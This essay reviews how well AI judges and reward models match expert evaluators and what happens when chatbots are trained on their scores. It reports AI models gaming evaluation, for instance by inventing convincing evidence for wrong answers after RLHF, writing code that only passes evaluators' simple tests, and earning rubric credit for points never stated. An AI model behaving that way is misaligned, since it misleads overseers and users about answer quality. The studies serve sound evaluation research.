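On average, the reward models agreed with the evaluators 58.2% of the time and the judges 53.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The paper calls the judges' result indistinguishable from chance, but individual judges differed widely. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro reached 68.7% on the English texts, while OpenAI's o3 reached only 42.0% on the Chinese ones. Guessing on the 600 Chinese pairs would almost always give between 46% and 54%, so o3's score reflects a tendency to choose the texts the evaluators didn't prefer.

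The abstract reports 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning, but that is one model's score on the English texts. Another model of this type and the same size scored only 57% in English, and the three models of this type averaged about 65% across both languages. The four reward models that give a score without reasoning averaged 52.7%. Two of those four have almost identical English results in every genre, which may be a copying error.

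In the model of visible and hidden quality, a judge with *c* = 0 agrees with experts 50% of the time when the answers have equal visible quality. The low averages therefore fit the shared-cues explanation, but they would also fit a judge that makes many random errors or can't identify good fiction. The researchers did not ask lay people to choose between the texts, so the low scores don't show that the judges share lay people's preferences. The paper also doesn't report how often a single evaluator would have matched the final verdict, so it is hard to say how far the judges fell short of that rate.

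The wording of the question is a less likely explanation here, because the prompt told the judges to choose by creativity, style and emotional resonance. As for inheritance, the reward models without written reasoning were trained on preferences and did about as badly as the general-purpose judges. Without versions of the same models from before that training, we can't tell whether it made their judgments better or worse.

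### The missing training comparison

To test whether model judges inherit lay raters' preferences, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model, one on experts' choices and one on lay raters' choices between the same answers. Both copies would then judge new answers under the same prompt. None of the studies here ran this experiment.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning (2025)* describes a suitable design for a related question, where language models' cognitive biases come from. It tunes different pretrained models on the same instruction data, and also tunes each model on different datasets. If a bias comes from tuning, models tuned on the same data should show similar patterns of bias. If it comes from pretraining, each model's pattern should stay the same across datasets.

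In dietetics, the design would need at least two pretrained models and two sets of labels, one from dietitians and one from lay people. If the judges' verdicts depended mainly on the labels, lay ratings could produce a judge that sides with lay people. If the verdicts depended mainly on the pretrained model, the raters would matter less than the text it had learned from. Testing the untuned models too would show whether they already sided with lay people before being trained on anyone's preferences.

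Even a clear result would not show where GPT-4 got its preferences, because OpenAI has released neither the model's pretrained version nor its preference data. It remains unproven that GPT-4, or any other judge that has not been compared with its pretrained version, inherited its preferences from lay raters.

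## Training on a judge's score and then asking experts

Training a chatbot on a judge's score could pass on the judge's blind spots, whatever their source. To test this, researchers would have to train on the score and then ask experts to compare the chatbot's answers from before and after training. Several studies have checked a gain in an easily obtained signal against a stricter measure, but that measure was usually an answer key or a panel of stronger models. The main exception is a study of machine learning research plans, in which experts confirmed the overall gain but found the trained model's plans less feasible.

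### Ranking chatbots and training one

A ranking compares different chatbots, and stronger chatbots tend to be better at most things. Training usually compares answers from the same chatbot to the same question, and among those answers, more of one quality may mean less of another. For example, an answer with more reassurance may have less room for warnings.

The model of visible and hidden quality shows how much this matters. The example comes from none of the studies. Suppose a chatbot writes 16 answers to a question and a program keeps the one with the highest visible quality *v*, which is all the judge sees. Both *v* and hidden quality *h* follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 16 random draws is on average 1.77 above the mean, so *v* rises by 1.77. If *v* and *h* have a correlation of *ρ*, then *h* changes by 1.77 × *ρ* on average. An expert who scores answers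 as *v + w·h* therefore sees this change:

change in expert's score = 1.77 × (1 + *w·ρ*)

| Correlation of *v* and *h* | Expert's score | Change in *h* | Change in expert's score | Judge and expert agree on two random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *v + h* | 0 | +1.77 | 75% |
| −0.6 | *v + h* | −1.06 | +0.71 | 65% |
| −0.6 | *v + 2h* | −1.06 | −0.35 | 46% |

The judge's score rises by 1.77 in all three cases. The expert's score rises by the same amount when the two qualities are independent, and by 40% of that when their correlation is −0.6. With the same correlation, an expert who gives hidden quality double weight scores the chosen answer lower than a random one.

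Even the judge in the last row could rank chatbots well. If one chatbot is better than another by 2 units on both *v* and *h*, this judge and the expert will agree on about 92% of comparisons between their answers. They agree on only 46% of comparisons between two answers from the same chatbot. A developer who tests the judge on pairs from strong and weak chatbots will miss this disagreement.

The figures in the table are not forecasts. In the example, gains and losses grow in proportion as selection gets stronger, but real scores can behave differently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a separate "gold" reward model to stand for true quality and found that its score reaches a peak as optimisation against a proxy reward model continues, so further optimisation can undo earlier gains. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that gold scores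 for answers to the same question can depart from a bell curve, particularly at the extremes, which is where the selected answers come from.

### Higher ratings without more correct answers

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers, largely from conversations that users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, and rated the models' answers as equal or better about 70% of the time.

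On tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitation models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style. In one example, a model explained the difference between two machine-learning methods in a neat list that was completely inaccurate. GPT-4's ratings as a judge followed the same trends as the crowd's.

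The crowd rated answers to different questions from those in the tests, so the results don't show how many of the highly rated answers were wrong. Gudibande and colleagues also trained their models on examples rather than on anyone's score. Fine-tuning on examples can add knowledge when the examples cover it, as it did when the researchers used 6,000 factual questions and answers. It can also improve experts' opinion of a model's writing, as it did when ChatGPT was fine-tuned on novelists' complete works.

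In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) came closer to the question by training models on approximations of human approval. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of preference training with a reward model. One task was to answer a question about a long story and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a program. For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and one on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because their human evaluators typically wrote only two or three simple tests.

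The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes. The stricter measure was an answer key for the reading task and a full set of tests for the programs.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
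| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. After training, the reading model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

However, the reading experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found that the reward models received the question and the argument but not the story. The model in training received only the beginning of each story, and GPT-4o estimated that this left 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. That model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check whether its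 answers were correct.

When Chandna and colleagues gave the full story to both, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They reran only the setting with general preferences and did not repeat the human evaluation. They also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short. Wen told them that the human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either, but those judges had other ways to check an argument.

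The rerun suggests that training on a general reward model can improve correctness when the reward model has the material it needs, and the original experiment shows that correctness may not improve when that material is missing. A judge without a dietitian's knowledge also lacks what it needs, but a chatbot trained on its verdicts may still have that knowledge, whereas Wen's reading model mostly had no way to find the right answer.

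### AI feedback compared with human feedback

Neither of those studies trained on a model judge's verdicts. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared such training with training on human ratings. RLAIF is the same method as RLHF, but with AI feedback instead of human feedback. A large version of Google's PaLM 2 chose between pairs of answers, the researchers trained a reward model on its choices, and a much smaller PaLM 2 learned from that reward model. Another copy of the smaller model learned from human choices.

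Human evaluators preferred the AI-trained model's summaries to the untrained baseline's 71% of the time, and preferred the human-trained model's 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. The evaluators rated 88% of the AI-trained model's replies to risky prompts as harmless, compared with 76% for the human-trained model and 64% for the baseline. AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much as human labelling.

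The evaluators were general annotators, and the tasks were ordinary conversation and summaries of Reddit posts. Their equal ratings can't show whether AI feedback repeats the blind spots of human feedback, because lay evaluators would rate the two trained models equally if both had picked up a fault that lay people don't notice, or if neither had. Lee and colleagues warn that AI feedback could transfer and amplify a judge's biases, and they recommend trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

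They also tried a version without a reward model, in which the judge scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. Evaluators preferred this version's summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time. Much recent work also uses a judge's score directly. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book-length survey, developers first used AI feedback to replace human preference labels and later to score answers against rubrics in fields where no program can check them. The later use brings AI feedback into the specialised fields where judges and experts are most likely to disagree. A later review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), still lists the effect of a judge's bias on training as a key question.

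### Research plans assessed by experts

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model on a judge's score and then asked domain experts about the result. The model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, wrote plans for reaching a given research goal. The judge was a copy of the same model that did not change during training. It scored each plan against a rubric that another model had drawn from a published paper, so it had information that the model in training lacked.

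Twenty-five machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared the plans a model wrote for 100 goals before and after training. Three experts assessed the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes for each assessment. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and the average score they gave rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

The gain varied by criterion. Experts preferred the trained model's plans 77% of the time for meeting the stated requirements and 73% for both soundness and likely results, but only 44% for clarity and 36% for feasibility, which included avoiding unnecessary steps.

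The plans may have become less feasible because the judge used in training overlooked a flaw. Its scores for how efficiently the plans used money and effort rose steadily during training, while those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger judge not used in training, fell. The experts' judgement of feasibility agreed with Claude's scores. The training judge apparently failed to penalise needless complexity, and training on its score produced more of it. The plans still improved enough in other ways for most experts to prefer them.

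Goel and colleagues also took steps that probably protected the gain. They penalised plans longer than 750 words because plans had grown much longer in early trials. They also used Claude to monitor training. Claude's score stopped rising after about 120 steps, although the training judge's overall score kept rising. The experts assessed the version from step 100, so their verdict does not show what further training would have done.

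Agreement was much weaker on individual plans than on the overall result. A panel of three leading models had a kappa of only 0.30 with the experts' consensus. The experts may not have agreed much with one another either. They were unanimous on 33 goals, favoring the trained model on 31 and the original on 2. If each expert had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan on every goal, the expected number of unanimous verdicts would be about 34 for the trained model and 3 for the original. Ties could change this comparison, but it suggests that the experts agreed more about which model was better overall than about which plan was better for a given goal.

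The study had no lay raters, and the experts did not carry out the plans. It shows that training with a noisy judge and a detailed rubric can still produce plans that experts value, at least when the researchers limit the plans' length and stop training early.

### Medical and scientific answers assessed by stronger judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues found that a similar method produced gains that did not last. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer medical and scientific questions. In some runs, GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, judged whether each answer met a rubric's criteria, and in others the stronger GPT-OSS-120B did. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its verdicts did not affect the training.

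With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and levelled off. The researchers also took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the last check, 25 steps earlier, and counted how many all three panel members rejected.

| Field and training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
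|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15% to 21% throughout |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 19% to 28% throughout |

GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria before training, but by the end of training, the panel rejected most of the new credits it gave. Typically, it had accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion or credited a point the answer never stated.

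Some of this increase could occur without the model learning to exploit the judge. Once an answer meets the easy criteria, fewer real improvements remain, so random errors account for a larger share of the criteria the judge newly marks as met. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, are harder to explain this way. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving to the end.

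Even the stronger judge did not guarantee better answers. When the panel of three models compared medical answers using the rubrics, it preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and about 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.

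The same judges gave clearly conflicting results when asked in two different ways, but this isn't an expert verdict. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and science experts on individual rubric criteria, not on overall preferences. In dietetics, GPT-4 agreed more with lay people than with experts on overall preference. Still, the result is informative because many judges favour long answers, and this panel marked the longer ones down.

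Length may partly explain the contrast with the research plans, since Goel and colleagues penalised long plans and Mahmoud's answers grew much longer during training. But the two studies also differed in their tasks, rubrics and final evaluators, so the effect of a length limit remains untested.

### Missing expert comparisons in medicine and law

Other studies that train medical models on judges' scores have also relied mainly on models to measure the gain. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports improvements in medicine and science, as evaluated by GPT-4o-mini. Goel and colleagues also trained a model on medical research plans, but only a panel of models assessed those plans.

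*Doctor-R1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to conduct medical consultations, and had two licensed physicians score 40 cases to check the model judge used in the evaluation. The physicians, the judge and GPT-4.1 all placed Doctor-R1 first among the open models. But the judge's rankings correlated only weakly with the physicians', at about 0.24. The first-place ranking also doesn't show how much Doctor-R1 improved through training, or whether training on a judge's score introduced faults that the judge had missed.

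None of these studies had clinicians or lawyers compare a model's answers from before and after training on a judge's score. The claim that such training makes medical or legal answers worse by experts' standards is therefore an inference. It rests on evidence that judges miss some faults professionals notice, and on signs from other tasks that training can increase faults a judge doesn't penalise. The research plans show that such a fault can grow while experts still prefer the trained model overall, so a study in medicine would need to count harmful answers separately from overall preferences. Such studies are difficult in large part because they take so much expert time. Goel's comparison took 225 hours, and the researchers could run it only once, after they finished developing the model.

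## Building expert knowledge into the judge

Experts have too little time to read every answer, so researchers have tried to give model judges some of what experts know. The simplest attempt, telling the judge to act as an expert, raised agreement with experts by one prompt in 25 in dietetics and by one in mental health. Most other remedies take more of the experts' time, although panels of models take none.

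### Panels of several judges

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges by averaging or voting. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in MedHELM, a collection of medical tests, a panel of models reached an intraclass correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. Both figures are low, and the panel has an advantage in this comparison because its score is an average of several.

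Averaging can't remove a blind spot that all the judges share, and shared blind spots are a particular risk when the judges come from one family of models. In 27 of the 49 studies in the review, all the judges were GPT models.

### Detailed guidelines and scored examples

Experts can write guidelines once, and a judge can then use them for every answer. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether finer guidelines help. It used 100 questions from real patients, each with one answer from a doctor and two from language models. Three physicians from a group of six rated each answer for correctness, relevance and whether it communicated risks. They rated some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time.

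| Kappa between physicians | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

GPT-4o received nearly the same two sets of guidelines, but the sentence-level version did not consistently raise its agreement with the physicians. On a three-point scale, agreement rose for correctness and risks but fell for relevance. When the researchers merged the sentence ratings into one yes-or-no verdict per answer, agreement fell for all three criteria.

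On correctness and relevance, GPT-4o still agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. For correctness, this doesn't show that GPT-4o can recognise a wrong answer, because the physicians considered nearly all the sentences correct. The study's version of kappa, like the one in the study of literary prose, is high when one verdict is that common. Two raters who each approved 95% of sentences at random would get a kappa of about 0.86.

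The physicians agreed least about risks, probably because a rater has to think of what an answer left out. General guidelines can include a reminder to look for missing warnings, but they don't list the warnings a particular patient needs.

Guidelines also require a judge capable of applying them. In *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues had judges compare generated sentences about oil and gas drilling with reference sentences. With a minimal prompt, the judge gave a single score. The detailed prompts listed eight weighted criteria, with half the weight on naming the right operation, and in one version a program added up the points. Instructions distilled from experts clearly helped judges with 70 billion parameters or more. Small judges misapplied the criteria, especially those about numbers and technical terms. In one example, the reference describes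 a 12¼-inch tool and the generated sentence a 12½-inch one. The judge was given both sentences, so missing information can't explain a small model's failure to penalise such a mismatch.

Scored examples take a little more expert time. Adding them to the prompt raised one model's agreement with a lawyer and lowered another's. Researchers can also use scored answers to revise the judge's instructions, but the revised instructions may fit only those answers. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), the researchers labelled 540 outputs themselves and refined a prompt until a DeepSeek model's verdicts matched their labels more closely. The DeepSeek model's weighted kappa was 0.555 on those outputs but 0.350 on 108 new ones. Kimi K3, using the same prompt, scored 0.71 on both sets.

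### Expert-written rubrics

With a rubric written for one question, the expert decides what a good answer must contain or avoid, and the judge only checks whether the answer meets those requirements.

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested this division on reports about security weaknesses in cloud systems. Without a rubric, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that omitted a serious finding, because the prompt did not tell it to check for completeness. With six hand-written checks per system, it caught every planted fault and passed about 96% of the sound reports. Two other Claude models gave almost the same results. Checks written by a model also caught every fault, but only about 4% of the sound reports passed, mostly because the checks required content that was not part of the task, such as repair advice. The standard therefore came mainly from the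 rubric, although the study tested only one developer's models as judges.

Precise yes-or-no questions can make evaluation faster and more consistent. *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* (Mallinar, Faranesh and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, replaced rating scales with a small set of these questions for each answer about diabetes, cardiovascular disease and obesity. Agreement rose among experts, among non-experts and in automated assessments, and rating took about half as long. The gain among non-experts suggests that the questions supplied some of the expertise. However, raters can agree on every question and still miss a danger that no question covers.

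The best-known test of this approach is HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI built with the help of 262 physicians. GPT-4.1 checks each answer against criteria that physicians wrote. To validate this grader, HealthBench compares its verdicts with physicians' judgments of whether answers met 34 general criteria. It measures agreement by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that a grader can't do well by always giving the more common verdict. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

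GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 for agreement with one another, depending on the theme of the conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) replicated the GPT-4.1 result on 3,000 items and found 0.707. On a smaller sample of 52 cases, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) found somewhat lower agreement for its graders (0.667 to 0.674) than between physicians (0.728). A good grader therefore agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, or slightly less, but neither agreement is very close, even when the criterion is written down.

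The physicians' check covered only the general criteria. When *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench to grade Google's AI summaries, 85% of the criteria each applied to a single conversation. These may be easier to check. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini matched trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items, although this figure is not corrected for chance and comes from one model's answers.

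Judges can make mistakes even when checking whether an answer includes a point. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that they can still give credit for a point after researchers have deleted it.

### A fault the rubric catches and one it misses

Suppose a person with advanced kidney disease asks a chatbot how to eat less salt. The chatbot recommends cooking with herbs, replacing table salt with a potassium-based substitute, talking to a dietitian and snacking on star fruit. The reply is friendly and well organised, so a judge asked for an overall preference might choose it.

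A dietitian wrote three criteria for this question. The last column of the table shows the verdicts after the chatbot replaces its advice on salt substitutes with a warning.

| Criterion | Original answer | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests ways to add flavour without salt | Met | Met |
| Warns that salt substitutes may contain potassium, which can build up dangerously in kidney disease | Not met | Met |
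| Recommends advice from a dietitian or doctor | Met | Met |
| Score | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

With the dietitian's rubric, the judge can detect a missing potassium warning that it would otherwise have missed. But the rubric has no item on star fruit, because the dietitian didn't expect anyone to recommend it. An answer that adds the potassium warning but still recommends star fruit therefore gets full marks. Star fruit contains a toxin that failing kidneys can't clear, and it can cause confusion and seizures.

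The dietitian could add an open criterion, such as "contains no other advice that is unsafe in kidney disease". This leaves part of the expert's work to the judge, so it helps only if the judge can identify star fruit as unsafe or is given a list of unsafe foods.

Asgari and colleagues measured the same problem and found that their hand-written rubrics caught none of the omissions the rubric writer had not foreseen. They then showed Claude Opus 5.5 a set of 36 reports labelled only "pass" or "fail" and had it revise a model-written rubric. The revised rubric passed about 80% of sound reports, up from 6%. It also caught all the unforeseen omissions, because it included an open check for any other real weakness. But the judge could compare each report with a complete inventory of the system, and a judge of dietary advice usually has no comparable list.

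The improvement was also easy to undo. When Opus revised the rubric again without labels, it removed most of the open checks, calling one of them vague. The catch rate for unforeseen omissions then fell to between 8% and 25%. A model revising a rubric can delete expert knowledge while appearing to tidy it up, so experts need to approve the changes.

### Expert rubrics as a training reward

Developers can also use rubric scores as the reward in training. Because human-written rubrics were scarce in medicine and science, *Rubrics as Rewards* had models write them from reference answers. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.1 draft rubrics for 7,034 medical questions, which 111 physicians then corrected. After training on this material, a small Qwen model's score on the hardest part of HealthBench rose from 5.2% to 22.9%. HealthBench also uses physicians' rubrics and a model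 grader, so the higher score doesn't show whether physicians would prefer the new answers.

The project also measured how far lay preferences differ from expert ones in medicine. For each question, three physicians chose the better of two answers that ordinary users or annotators had already compared. Individual physicians matched the lay choice on 60% to 64% of pairs. All three agreed on 55.2%, which implies that two physicians agreed on about 70% on average. Lay preferences are therefore a poor substitute for a physician's, but another physician's are only moderately better.

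In a smaller experiment, *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model to follow complex instructions, using an average of about seven expert-curated criteria per prompt. The judge cost about $12 in total. The rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but this gain is probably inflated because the researchers picked the best of ten versions on the same 81 prompts they used to measure it.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that rewarding a checklist can make answers worse in ways the checklist doesn't cover. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on rubric scores lowered a measure of how appropriate the answers were by 28.9 points in medicine and 11.2 in science, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In medicine, a model could earn credit by naming a checklist item without analysing it, or by adding unrequested material.

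### Tuning a judge on expert labels

Researchers can also train the judge on experts' verdicts. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, has 30 yes-or-no criteria for each case. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 52,209 decisions by physicians about whether answers met these criteria. They set aside another 82,500 decisions to test it, all about answers from 11 models that were not represented in the training data.

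So a small, cheap judge can learn to apply a rubric as physicians do. But the researchers split the training and test data by which model wrote the answers. If the same cases appear in both sets, the judge may have learned how physicians apply the criteria for those cases, and it could do worse on new ones. The researchers still use GPT-5.1 as their main grader because it has not learned from the benchmark's labels.

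Tuning can't fix a rubric with the wrong criteria. When physicians wrote their own answers to 285 of the cases, they met 34% of the criteria on average, while 11 leading models met between 40% and 52% across the benchmark. The models may have given better advice, but a 30-item rubric also favours long answers over a physician's brief ones. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports length-adjusted scores on HealthBench Professional, a set of clinicians' questions.

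### Sending selected answers to people

A judge can also handle routine answers and pass doubtful ones to an expert. Choosing which ones to pass on is difficult because a judge with a blind spot may be confident when it is wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a judge can recognise when it should abstain.

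*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used selective review to correct the reference answers in a benchmark of medical calculations. Physicians recalculated 50 answers that the system had flagged. The original answers differed from the physicians' by 72.7% on average, and the system's new answers by 20.1%. These results show that the system improved the flagged answers, but not how many errors remained among those it didn't flag.

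Too many flags can also waste reviewers' time. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, whose AI tools serve millions of teachers. Model judges check samples of the tools' output for problems such as false claims or mishandled crises, and analysts review the flags. A second model failed to confirm 94% of 140,000 flags from six months of checks.

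The company changed the judge models, softened the rubrics so that only clear failures counted, and ran many judges up to five times on each answer. A single pass was enough to clear an answer. If a judge wrongly flags a sound answer in 10% of runs, independently each time, three runs will all flag it in only 0.1% of cases. But if the judge catches a real fault in 90% of runs, at least one of three runs will miss the fault and clear the answer about 27% of the time. Repeating the same judge removes random false alarms, but it doesn't reveal faults that the judge consistently misses.

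On 2,482 artificial test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88 while the number of confirmed failures rose from 24 to 43. The share of correct flags rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The new settings also caught all 570 severe failures in a separate test set.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the company checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand, and it measured the result on the same cases it had used to choose the settings. Still, the improvement is too large for these problems to explain easily. The company also made the three changes together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

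Of the 43 confirmed failures, 30 were malformed or cut-off replies, which a non-expert could recognise. All 20 flags for incomplete answers were false. The case is good evidence that better settings can save reviewers time, but weak evidence that they help a judge notice what a professional would.

### How much expert work remains

The 75-fold cost advantage of a model judge in Rwanda covers only the price of each rating and leaves out the expert time spent building and testing the judge. How much that time adds to the cost per rating depends mainly on how many answers the developer grades with the same rubric.

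Physicians in CQA-EVAL took about four minutes to rate a whole answer. In ClinAlign, physicians spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each rubric, at a cost of $2.16. That is quick, since each rubric required at least five steps by physicians, including three choices between answers and two reviews. Physicians who write rubrics from scratch would need longer.

Suppose a developer needs rubrics for 100 questions and has three physicians rate 100 answers to test the judge. At these speeds, that takes about 29 hours of expert time. Having one physician rate 1,000 answers would take 66 hours, so using the judge would still take 44% as much expert time. With 10,000 answers to the same 100 questions, that figure falls to about 4%. A developer whose users keep asking new kinds of questions will save much less.

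The test of the judge most needs protecting, because everything else depends on it. In Li and colleagues' review, 13 of the 49 healthcare studies used no human evaluators, and the others used a median of three. A small panel can be enough if its members work independently. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) had three chief physicians, who had not helped write the rubrics, each assess the same 159 answers. It compared each physician with a reference based on the other two, which is a fairer comparison and resembles the alternative annotator test.

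They also set a pass mark, so they could not decide afterwards what counted as good agreement. The judge passed if it did at least as well as the lower quartile of the physicians, or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average. Under the second condition, though, a smaller sample makes it easier for a mediocre judge to pass, because it widens the interval.

A test sample also needs enough sound answers and enough seriously flawed ones, with results reported separately for each group. One model-written rubric in Asgari and colleagues' study failed 98.6% of the flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of the sound ones. It would still be 89% accurate on a set in which 90% of the reports were flawed. Serious faults are rare in ordinary answers. If 5% of answers contain one, a random sample of 100 will include only about five.

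Developers can create more severe failures for testing the judge by planting faults in answers. At MagicSchool, the smallest set of severe failures had 12 cases and the largest had 79. If a judge catches all 12, its true catch rate could still be as low as 73.5%. If it catches all 79, the lower limit is 95.4%. Experts still need to read some unaltered answers that the judge has accepted. If they read 100 chosen at random and find no serious fault, up to about 3% of the accepted answers could still contain one.
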